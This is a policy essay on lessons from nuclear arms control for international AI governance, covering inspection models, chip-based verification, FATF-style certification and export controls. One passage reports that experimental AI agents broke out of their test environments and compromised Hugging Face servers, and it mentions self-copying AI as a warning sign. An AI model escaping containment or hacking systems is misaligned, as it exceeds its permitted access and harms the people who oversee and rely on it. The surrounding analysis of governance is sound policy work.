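Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for being caught. S is what the deal saves both sides together, and therefore the most the other state can offer as a reward. δ is the weight each side gives to the next period compared with this one. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, which the cheater forfeits if the attempt is detected or if it succeeds and becomes obvious. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

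Suppose S is 2, k is 0.2, λ is 5 percent and δ is 0.99, all invented numbers. Detection then needs to work about 10 percent of the time in each period if G is 10, and about 89 percent of the time if G is 40. A weapon that would transform the balance of power therefore requires far closer monitoring, which is one reason a ban on the first bomb is harder to verify than a cap of a hundred bombs.

Inspectors raise τ, but they may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of openness, that state would do better to attack than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the openness needed to catch cheating lies below that level. The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was complying.

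Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is their strongest example. American intelligence had people inside the inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran Saddam's personal security, and inspectors needed to see his palaces. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such places. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended.

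The theory also explains why the 2015 agreement gave inspectors wide access to Iran's civil nuclear plants but little to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, a feature critics disliked. Coe and Vaynman thought that easy access to the bases would have given the United States targeting information, so Iran would probably have refused. The bombing in 2025 and 2026 shows that the fear of attack was realistic. It also qualifies Vaynman and Volpe's view that nuclear inspections are fairly safe to accept, because that safety applies to a country's other forces and not to the nuclear plants, which may themselves be the target.

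The model leaves out a problem that recurs in the nuclear cases. It has one state both detect cheating and respond to it, but in practice the IAEA detects cheating and the Security Council responds, and a permanent member can veto the response.

Better inspection methods can ease the conflict. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised they could not accept the same inspections by the Soviets. They settled on a sensor at the factory gate that showed only whether a missile was of the banned type. Coe and Vaynman also list neutral inspectors, such as the IAEA, as a remedy, provided both sides trust them to report cheating and keep everything else secret.

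Daley doubts that better monitoring technology will always help with AI. Analysis that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from harmless data, so the monitored country may respond by sharing less. Even with better technology, someone has to decide how much monitoring is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

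### Two bans by purpose

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have banned individual countries from whole activities, such as mining uranium. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons instead ban activities according to their purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and a factory may use a poisonous chemical to make something harmless. Governments could hardly have banned the activities themselves without closing much of the chemical and pharmaceutical industries, but a ban based on purpose requires inspectors to judge intentions.

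| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members in 2024 | 193 | 187 |
| Routine inspection | Yes, by an agency modelled on the IAEA | None |
| Inspection on suspicion | At 12 hours' notice, with no right of refusal | No formal process |
| Permanent support | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | A unit of three full-time staff |

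The Soviet Union, a sponsor of the biological convention, ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. The convention provided no means of detecting it, and the West learned its scale from defectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol because, its ambassador said, a cheater could still hide significant work in facilities that nobody had to declare, and because officials worried about commercial secrets. The protocol would thus have exposed too much about American companies while still revealing too little to catch cheating, as expected in the dead zone.

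Chemical inspectors have achieved more. They had overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023. But no government had requested an inspection on suspicion of a violation by 2024, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Investigators documented this and the members suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russian vetoes protected it in the Security Council. The comparison supports inspection, though less strongly than the two records suggest, because the biological treaty's lack of inspectors partly reflected how little its members would accept. The Soviet government would probably have refused a biological treaty with real inspectors.

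### Lessons from five agreements

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, looked for lessons for AI in the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the two conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporters coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. For each they examined its purpose, powers, structure and a case of non-compliance. They conclude that:

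- Verification is essential, as the biological convention shows by its absence.
- Governing bodies usually reserve influence for the most advanced states while giving every region a voice. On the IAEA's board, 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology.
- Members have to trade transparency against commercial and state secrets, and will probably accept more intrusion when they see more danger.
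- Rules have to keep up with the technology, which takes expert staff. Such people may not want to join a body that only polices.
- Sharing benefits gives states a reason to join and stay.
- Enforcement usually depends on somebody else, often the Security Council.

Iraq qualifies the first conclusion, because inspectors there verified the declared material correctly but missed the programme. Strong verification may also reflect good political conditions more than it creates them. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. The biological convention scored 18.8. The highest scores went to START I (58.7), New START (56.8), the intermediate-range missile treaty (53.7) and the 2015 Iran agreement (48.8). Wan and colleagues attribute the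 high scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other. Symmetry does not explain the Iran agreement's score, because only Iran was inspected.

The scores depend on weights that the team chose during a two-day event, but the agreements at the top lead by a clear margin. None of those four agreements is still in operation, while the Biological Weapons Convention remains in force with almost universal membership. Demanding rules evidently don't preserve an agreement once a major party loses interest. Wasil and colleagues wrote before New START expired and before the attacks on Iran, and both events support their warning that an agreement can depend on whether a few key states keep their word.

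Enforcement by consensus has the same weakness. Russia has used its vote in the Wassenaar Arrangement to block updates to the control lists, and the other members cannot expel it because expulsion also requires consensus. Smaller groups avoid the deadlock but lack the authority to bind outsiders, which is why the nuclear exporters came to look like a cartel.

The nuclear record should make designers most cautious about the advice on sharing benefits, because fuel-cycle aid may be linked to weapons. Wasil and colleagues recommend sharing "safe and responsible applications", which is sensible if someone can tell in advance which ones those are.

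## Proposals for an international AI agency on the nuclear model

Wasil and colleagues drew lessons from five agreements, but most people who call for an international AI agency have only the IAEA in mind. The idea became prominent in May 2023, when OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in a blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like an IAEA, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release. The Pope and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea that year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

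Enthusiasm faded within a year. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that the problems and the parties involved were too varied, and world politics too difficult, for a single body to govern AI. They expected several overlapping institutions instead.

### The proposals of 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, scientists from the United States, China, Britain and other countries proposed that each government create an AI safety authority to register the AI systems within its borders. An international body would help these authorities agree on warning signs, such as an AI system copying itself, according to a news report on Portside. A year later, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* expected American opposition to prevent an agreement, and with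 a few weeks left governments have not reached one.

OpenAI revived its earlier idea in 2026, shortly before President Trump visited Beijing. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed an American-led body that would include China and be modeled partly on the IAEA (Arab48, 2026). White House officials, who had earlier been wary of global AI governance, did not immediately comment.

In July, the public learned that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of their test environments and compromised servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta later reported hacking incidents of their own, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Most of the autumn's proposals responded to these events, and they differ in how much they borrow from the IAEA.

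The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, two experts in a long-running American-Chinese dialogue. They asked both governments to keep AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. They did not propose an agency. Their model is Cold War crisis management, which addressed the worry that one side would mistake an accident for an attack.

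In late September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to something close to the hotline. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text says "Super Intelligence" throughout because Trump dislikes the term AI. The channel will be useful only if officials answer it, and Chinese officials did not take American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

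The Norwegian and Finnish leaders, Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb, went further on 21 September, when they published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

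Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, as A News reported. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb also personally prefers a new UN body of that kind, but left the form open because some governments distrust the UN. The signatories did not ask for a pause in AI development or set the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by late October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

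On 13 October, 463 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower request. They asked developers to keep models that can carry out cyberattacks off outside networks by default. They also called for an international body to write standards for connecting such models more safely. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public. The signatories conceded that some of the incidents were "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reported.

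This is mostly the equivalent of nuclear safety work, which the IAEA does without compulsory inspections. The body proposed in the letter could begin without inspectors, and a government could support it without admitting any foreigner to a data centre. It is the most modest of the agency proposals and perhaps the easiest to set up. The closest step so far is a declaration made in Paris on 9 November. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

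### The IAEA's jobs and their AI equivalents

The leaders' call is a page long, and the scientists were mainly concerned with containment, so neither text explains how an inspecting agency would work. Belfield explains this in a plan that pairs an International AI Agency, which would set standards, monitor compliance and share benefits, with a Secure Chips Agreement, which would play the role of the NPT.

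| Job | IAEA | AI agency in Belfield's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What members declare | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Large training runs, data centres, security measures and test results |
| What the agency counts | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and their use |
| Who inspects | About 275 inspectors | Remote monitoring first, auditors in data centres later |
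| Who judges | A board of 35 governments | Left open |
| Who enforces | The UN Security Council, and exporters | Countries that make advanced chips |
| What members gain | Technical cooperation and nuclear trade | Chips, research and computing infrastructure |

Under Belfield's 2024 proposal, companies would declare a training run to their government before starting it if it used more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Governments would eventually have to approve such runs in advance, and the agency would harmonise their rules. Belfield bases the threshold on computing power because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Early declaration would also avoid the late reporting that the old nuclear rules allowed in Iraq. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order already required companies to report large runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

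Counting would start with a registry of advanced chips. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough at first. To check that a chip is where its owner says, a verifier could send it a coded challenge and time the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds after t seconds is at most c·t/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A response within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, while a chip 8,000 kilometres away needs at least 53 milliseconds. Belfield writes that a chip diverted to China would respond a few microseconds late, but the actual delay would be thousands of times longer, which makes the check easier.

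Knowing where the chips are still doesn't tell anyone what they are doing. Training is a matter of capacity and time, much like enrichment:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds

An H100, a standard Nvidia chip of 2023, might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would then take about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 2,900 chips for 1,000 days. An agency could use such figures to set a "significant quantity" of chips. Unlike the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium, this quantity would not stay fixed, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, then after five years about 900 of the same chips could do in 100 days what had taken 29,000. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies under inspection.

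For inspection, Belfield favours methods that reveal little. A monitor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late is probably busy with something else. The monitor learns only that the chip is in use, not what it is computing, which protects trade secrets. But a busy chip may be serving ordinary customers, so the monitor would need other evidence before accusing anyone of a secret training run. Visits to data centres would come last, to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring. Belfield expects that to take years, and notes that the IAEA agreed its standard inspection rules some thirteen years after its founding.

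Nobody has said much about who would judge whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. The IAEA's board can vote on Iran because inspectors report their findings to it in kilograms and percentages. Support for the leaders' call suggests that some governments would meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but establishing that requires testing the model, and the developer controls access to it. Governments can also block access. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the Trump administration had been stopping American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests, and lifted the block only in October.

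Enforcement is the most developed part of Belfield's plan. Following the NPT's export rule, parties to the Secure Chips Agreement would not sell large numbers of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by complying. These export limits would need the active support of only a few governments, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and no Security Council vote.

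But it would do little about the United States, and less about China as China's own chips improve. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely start as a club of American allies without China. The IAEA has the same gap, since the five recognised weapon states choose what it may inspect on their territory. That was tolerable when the main goal was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. With AI, the gap would leave out the two countries whose companies build the most powerful models, and the incidents of 2026 happened inside those companies.

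### Chips as the new uranium

Belfield's plan assumes that compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, can fill the role that uranium has in nuclear governance. Girish Sastry and colleagues, including Belfield, argued for this in 2024. Their argument, as Hatz (2025) summarises it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is that training also depends on data and algorithms, but those are intangible, while chips are physical objects that few companies can make.

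AI hardware looks easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield reports that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. Inspectors could also ignore nearly all the world's chips, because only about one in 400,000 is among the most advanced AI chips.

Another advantage of chips over uranium is that they go out of date. Venezuela's reactor fuel was still a security risk more than thirty years after the reactor closed. A company that stops receiving new chips falls behind within a few years, so a supplier keeps its leverage after the first sale, as sellers of reactor fuel do.

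Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms control in 2023, was cautiously hopeful for similar reasons. According to Hatz, he thinks the problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods and institutions early.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison fails in some respects. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than nuclear material. Moving a rack of processors leaves no traces like the particles that IAEA inspectors collect at enrichment plants. A registry can track new chips from the factory, but it would start without the many chips that companies have already sold.

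The more serious difference is that a finished model can be copied. Stolen plutonium is missing from the next inventory, but a thief who copies a model's trained parameters, or weights, leaves the developer's copy in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Controlling chips then helps only partly. A thief with few chips could not run the model for millions of users, but may still be able to use it to plan an attack.

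Protecting weights is therefore closer to nuclear security than to safeguards, and international rules have been weakest on security. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. In 2024 no AI company reached the third level, which would probably stop cybercriminals, let alone the levels meant to stop a foreign state. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and nobody can recall them as governments have recalled reactor fuel.

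The analogy also depends on progress continuing to require enormous amounts of computation, which Belfield calls his key assumption. He writes that the proposals would be much less compelling if developers found ways to use less computation or to spread training across many sites. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026) observes that Chinese models are closing in on the leading American ones, often at a much lower cost. This suggests that a lead in chips produces less of a lead in models than the analogy with uranium implies, though it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

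### Objections and replies

Critics have objected to an IAEA for AI since 2023, and Hatz found the same few complaints throughout the literature. One is that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the economy, while nuclear weapons have one purpose. Belfield responds that the agency should cover only the largest training runs, which he expected five to ten companies to carry out. This would avoid the need for inspectors in every office, but the models the agency covered would still be general-purpose. The same model may write software for a bank and find a way into the bank's computers, so an agency cannot approve the civil version and forbid the dangerous one. Enrichment plants, which can serve civil or military purposes, are therefore a closer comparison than bombs, and governments still argue about how to control such plants.

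A second complaint is that private firms lead in AI, whereas governments built the first reactors. The nuclear experience is more helpful here than critics allow, because private companies in Germany and Japan ran much of the industry that the IAEA began to inspect in the 1970s. Their governments signed the agreements and answered for the companies. The remaining difficulty is that AI companies know far more about their systems than their governments do, though some of the US Atomic Energy Commission's staff also knew far more than its commissioners.

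Others say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that the main states showed "a remarkable degree of agreement" that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models would supply the missing evidence. The events of 2026 partly support this, since Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel after the Hugging Face attack. But people have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the incidents engineering failures, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI, as CNA reported.

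The objection also assumes too much about the 1940s, when the Baruch Plan failed even though Washington and Moscow both knew what the bomb could do. Hatz cites a 2025 study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the bomb. On this view, an AI agreement depends more on a shared interest in restraint than on shared fear, and the two leading AI powers do not yet have that interest.

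One critic wrote that the IAEA model had "already failed". Belfield disagrees, and says most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting non-compliance. He was writing before the attacks on Iran, after which the agency lost track of the country's enriched uranium. But inspectors had kept count of it until then, so the failure was mostly one of enforcement. Enforcement would be harder for an AI agency that reported to the Security Council, because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. Belfield's chip agreement avoids the veto, which is a good reason to prefer it to a copy of the IAEA.

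The objection that an agency would take too long to set up is harder to answer. The IAEA opened more than three years after Eisenhower proposed it, and the Additional Protocol came forty years after that. Belfield calls his plan incremental and says it may take years or decades. He also relied on a network of national AI safety institutes to build the foundations, but according to Perfil the American institute has since shifted its focus from safety to national security and competition with China.

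### What the analogy is good for

Hatz takes a different approach to these objections. She reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and sorted them by problem:

- Some look at the early years of a powerful technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got through wartime security at Los Alamos, and concludes that nobody should postpone AI safety work in the hope that secrecy will hold.
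- Some look at rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from racing to superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the attempt.
- A third group compares international institutions, above all the IAEA.
- The newest group looks at domestic safety rules, such as the requirement that a nuclear operator show in advance that its plant is safe. Hatz finds these authors quite optimistic.

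Her main finding is that most uses of the analogy don't require the two technologies to be alike. Scholars can use it to describe competition between states and to see what won't work. It also makes bold ideas respectable, since officials once seriously proposed handing atomic energy to an international owner. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because of some difference is also useful.

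This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but a weaker defence of any particular proposal. If similarities and differences both count as useful, it is hard to see what could show that the analogy was unhelpful. The selection of studies also favours the conclusion. Hatz included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. She cites many critics, but people who thought the comparison useless were unlikely to have written any of the 43 studies.

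"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea of sabotage as deterrence, is useful as a description of what rivals might do to each other's data centres. As a policy, its closest real test is the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants, which damaged the plants and also ended the inspections.

### A standards body without inspectors

Some experts on the IAEA proposals have moved away from inspection. In 2023 Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance at Oxford, and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared an agreement to limit the spread of advanced AI, an agreement based on verification, and an international monopoly like the one proposed in 1946. They noted that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but might require states to give up some sovereignty, and thought it too soon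 to say which of the three was most feasible.

Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, argued for a body that governments could set up within months. It would write safety standards, certify the countries whose laws met them and name those whose laws did not. The standards might forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks and require outside evaluation of the strongest models. They might also require people to closely supervise any AI that builds its own successor, and to be able to stop it. The body would not send inspectors. Its staff could read American law to find out whether the United States makes companies report incidents. They would also get data from the companies that supply computing power, and some directly from developers.

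The model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Members must then apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries. Banks, fearing fines of billions of dollars, often stop doing business in those countries. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

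For AI, members would refuse to buy products from badly regulated countries or to sell them what they need. As examples of such supplies, Trager cites Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese chipmaking materials. Shlomit Wagman, who helped design and evaluate the financial standards, made a similar case in Fortune (2026). She argues that private companies already run AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide, much as banks handle money, and that FATF worked because it divided duties between governments and the private sector.

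This design deals well with two weaknesses of the nuclear model. Many companies and governments enforce the rules at once, so no single veto can block enforcement, and a body without a treaty can change its standards quickly. The design also doesn't require agreement on what an inspector may see. Trager expects China and the United States to join, especially if their trading partners do.

That last expectation is doubtful. Banks obey FATF largely because they need access to dollars, which gives the United States considerable power to enforce FATF's lists. A list that named the United States would have to work against the country with the most leverage over the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which also depend on it for their defence. The pressure would work better on smaller countries that wanted to host unregulated data centres, the "compute havens" that also worry Belfield.

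Reviewing laws is also easy mainly because it reveals little about compliance. An assessor who read a country's statutes would know less about what was happening there than the inspectors who missed Iraq's weapons programme, and would depend on data from chip owners and developers to catch a company that ignored the law. Trager presents the body as a foundation for later measures, and it is more convincing in that role than as a substitute for inspection. Belfield puts the two approaches on a spectrum, and an agency could begin by certifying countries and later add visits to data centres, much as the IAEA widened its inspections over forty years.

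### Whether the agency should promote AI

Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would copy the IAEA's double mandate almost word for word. It would "accelerate and enlarge the contribution" of advanced AI to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure as far as it could that nobody developed it unsafely. It would promote AI through training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good. He cites a French government commission that in 2024 proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a World AI Organization to write binding standards.

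The other proposers are more reserved about sharing AI. Under the leaders' call, oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI, and every region should get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, but the proposed institution would have no duty to spread the technology. The October scientists ask only for standards and records of failures, and Trager treats benefits as an incentive to comply.

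An AI agency would have less need to promote its technology than the IAEA had in 1957. Few countries could then get a reactor without a foreign government's help, whereas AI companies sell their products almost everywhere and many developers give their models away. An agency that promoted AI would also have the conflict of interest that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. Helping a health ministry test a model before using it would serve both promotion and safety with much less conflict.

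The political case for a double mandate is stronger. Most governments will never host a large training run, so a body that only polices such runs has little to offer them, and one controlled by the chip exporters would soon attract the complaints that buyers made about the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Perfil's columnist already makes a similar complaint about the Global Partnership on AI, whose 46 members must endorse principles that some had no say in writing. China has announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 38 countries, which is meant to help developing countries adopt AI. Governments that want such help can now get it from a body whose main purpose is to promote AI, and a safety agency would have to give them some other reason to join.

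## Trading access for restraint: AI chips and models

A safety agency for AI would need something to offer besides inspections. Nuclear exporters offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that gave up the bomb and let inspectors in. The nearest equivalents in AI are advanced chips and the strongest models, and several writers have designed schemes that trade access to them for restraint. The United States already attaches conditions to its chip exports, but it mostly asks buyers to keep the chips away from China, which is a different kind of restraint.

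### Three proposed bargains

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name and idea from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under the proposal, member countries would regulate the most capable AI systems developed or used on their territory and share the benefits of safe ones with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also keep high-risk systems away from non-members, so that non-members could not undercut the rules. The safety rules would apply only to models whose tested abilities posed a real risk to global security, and national law would cover the rest.

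The countries that profit most from AI would pay for the benefits, and recipients could choose among cheaper access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to shape the offer because many developing countries feel that the IAEA's aid never lived up to its promises. A central organisation would write standards for members to put into their own laws. Its experts would conduct inspections, members would review one another, and the strongest members would also use their intelligence services. Members could expel a country that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced chips and software. That threat is serious because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, by O'Keefe's figures.

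The weakness, as O'Keefe acknowledges, is that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. A supplier can end access to a hosted model in a day, but it cannot take back weights. The help that is easiest to withdraw also leaves the recipient most dependent on the supplier, so suppliers will probably prefer to offer different kinds of help from those poorer countries want.

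Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, propose a scheme closer to the NPT, which they call NPT+. A few great powers would keep the most advanced AI and agree on norms for using it. Other countries would forgo the underlying technology in return for compensation, which could include using the models through an online interface while the developer keeps the weights. Governments would mainly track chips that cross borders, which is less intrusive than checking what happens inside a country. The great powers might need to disclose only information such as their military doctrines. Smaller states would get the economic benefits and, perhaps, security guarantees, without entering a race they were unlikely to win.

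Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such a regime to weaken over time. Excluded countries would resent what they lost, and companies that wanted to sell to them would lobby for looser rules. This pressure would grow as the danger seemed to fade. After the Cold War, CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc, gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. Great powers also tend to overlook breaches by friendly countries. The American exemption for India and the Saudi agreement fit this pattern.

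NPT+ would also divide the world into haves and have-nots, and it has no equivalent of the NPT's promise to negotiate on disarmament. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues draw a related lesson from the Baruch Plan, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

Whether access can be traded for restraint depends largely on whether countries can enjoy the benefits of AI without having the technology itself. Countries can benefit from nuclear power this way because they can run reactors on imported fuel. Emery-Xu and colleagues think restricting the chips that train dangerous models will be difficult or impossible if ordinary businesses come to need the same chips.

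In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick compare two ways of sharing technology. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, makes vaccines affordable for poorer countries and leaves them largely free to run their own programmes. Article IV of the NPT promises access to nuclear technology, but only to countries that accept safeguards. Klein and Patrick expect AI to fall between the two. Countries that received chips, models or money would follow safety standards and refrain from some kinds of development. They leave open who would check compliance, and expect the checks to be weaker than the IAEA's because AI is less obviously linked to a catastrophic weapon.

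Their main worry is that strict Western terms could drive buyers to China, which attaches fewer conditions to its technology. They think the NPT faced an easier task because Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop the spread of weapons and buyers had no other supplier, but the Shah and India both did have other suppliers. Competition between sellers weakened the conditions on nuclear technology but did not eliminate them, so competition from China is a reason to keep conditions on AI modest, not necessarily to drop them.

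### What Washington asks of chip buyers

Belfield traces the start of a nonproliferation regime for chips to the American export controls of October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended those controls to most of the world in a tiered rule. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that certain allies would be exempt and that small orders, such as those from universities, would not need a licence. Other countries faced caps, but FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that the rule also offered larger supplies to "responsible foreign entities and destinations" that agreed to safety and security measures. This was probably the closest any government has come to offering AI chips on terms like those used for nuclear technology.

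The rule had little support. Nvidia said it would control technology already found in gaming PCs and do nothing for security. Critics quoted by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called the tiers unenforceable, and even some NATO allies were unhappy with them. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised keeping some version of the tiers, with better terms for India, Israel and Poland, and using chips as leverage in deals with countries that both Washington and Beijing were courting.

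The new administration emphasised exports more. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of American AI in packages that combine chips, models and applications. The same month CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they would want fewer cutting-edge data centres of their own. Similarly, nuclear exporters have long sold fuel to make enrichment plants seem unnecessary.

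The United Arab Emirates got the most generous terms. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the announcements page of the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, records that in July 2026 the Emirati government and certain companies became eligible to receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. The Emirates also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. In 2009 the country accepted the strictest terms of any American nuclear partner to get reactors, but for chips it offered mainly investment and its alliance with the United States.

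Since January 2026, BIS has also considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The seller must show that American customers will not face a shortage, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25 percent tariff, announced the day after the rule, on advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States. Importers would therefore owe the tariff on chips made in Taiwan when they arrived for testing. Military and intelligence buyers can still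 expect a refusal, but other Chinese companies make no promises about the safety of the models they train.

### The rules since November 2026

The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. They formally repeal the tiers and close a gap that had allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or some 20 other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

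A limit of 750 H100s is fairly tight. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 750 of them would need about 386 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶.

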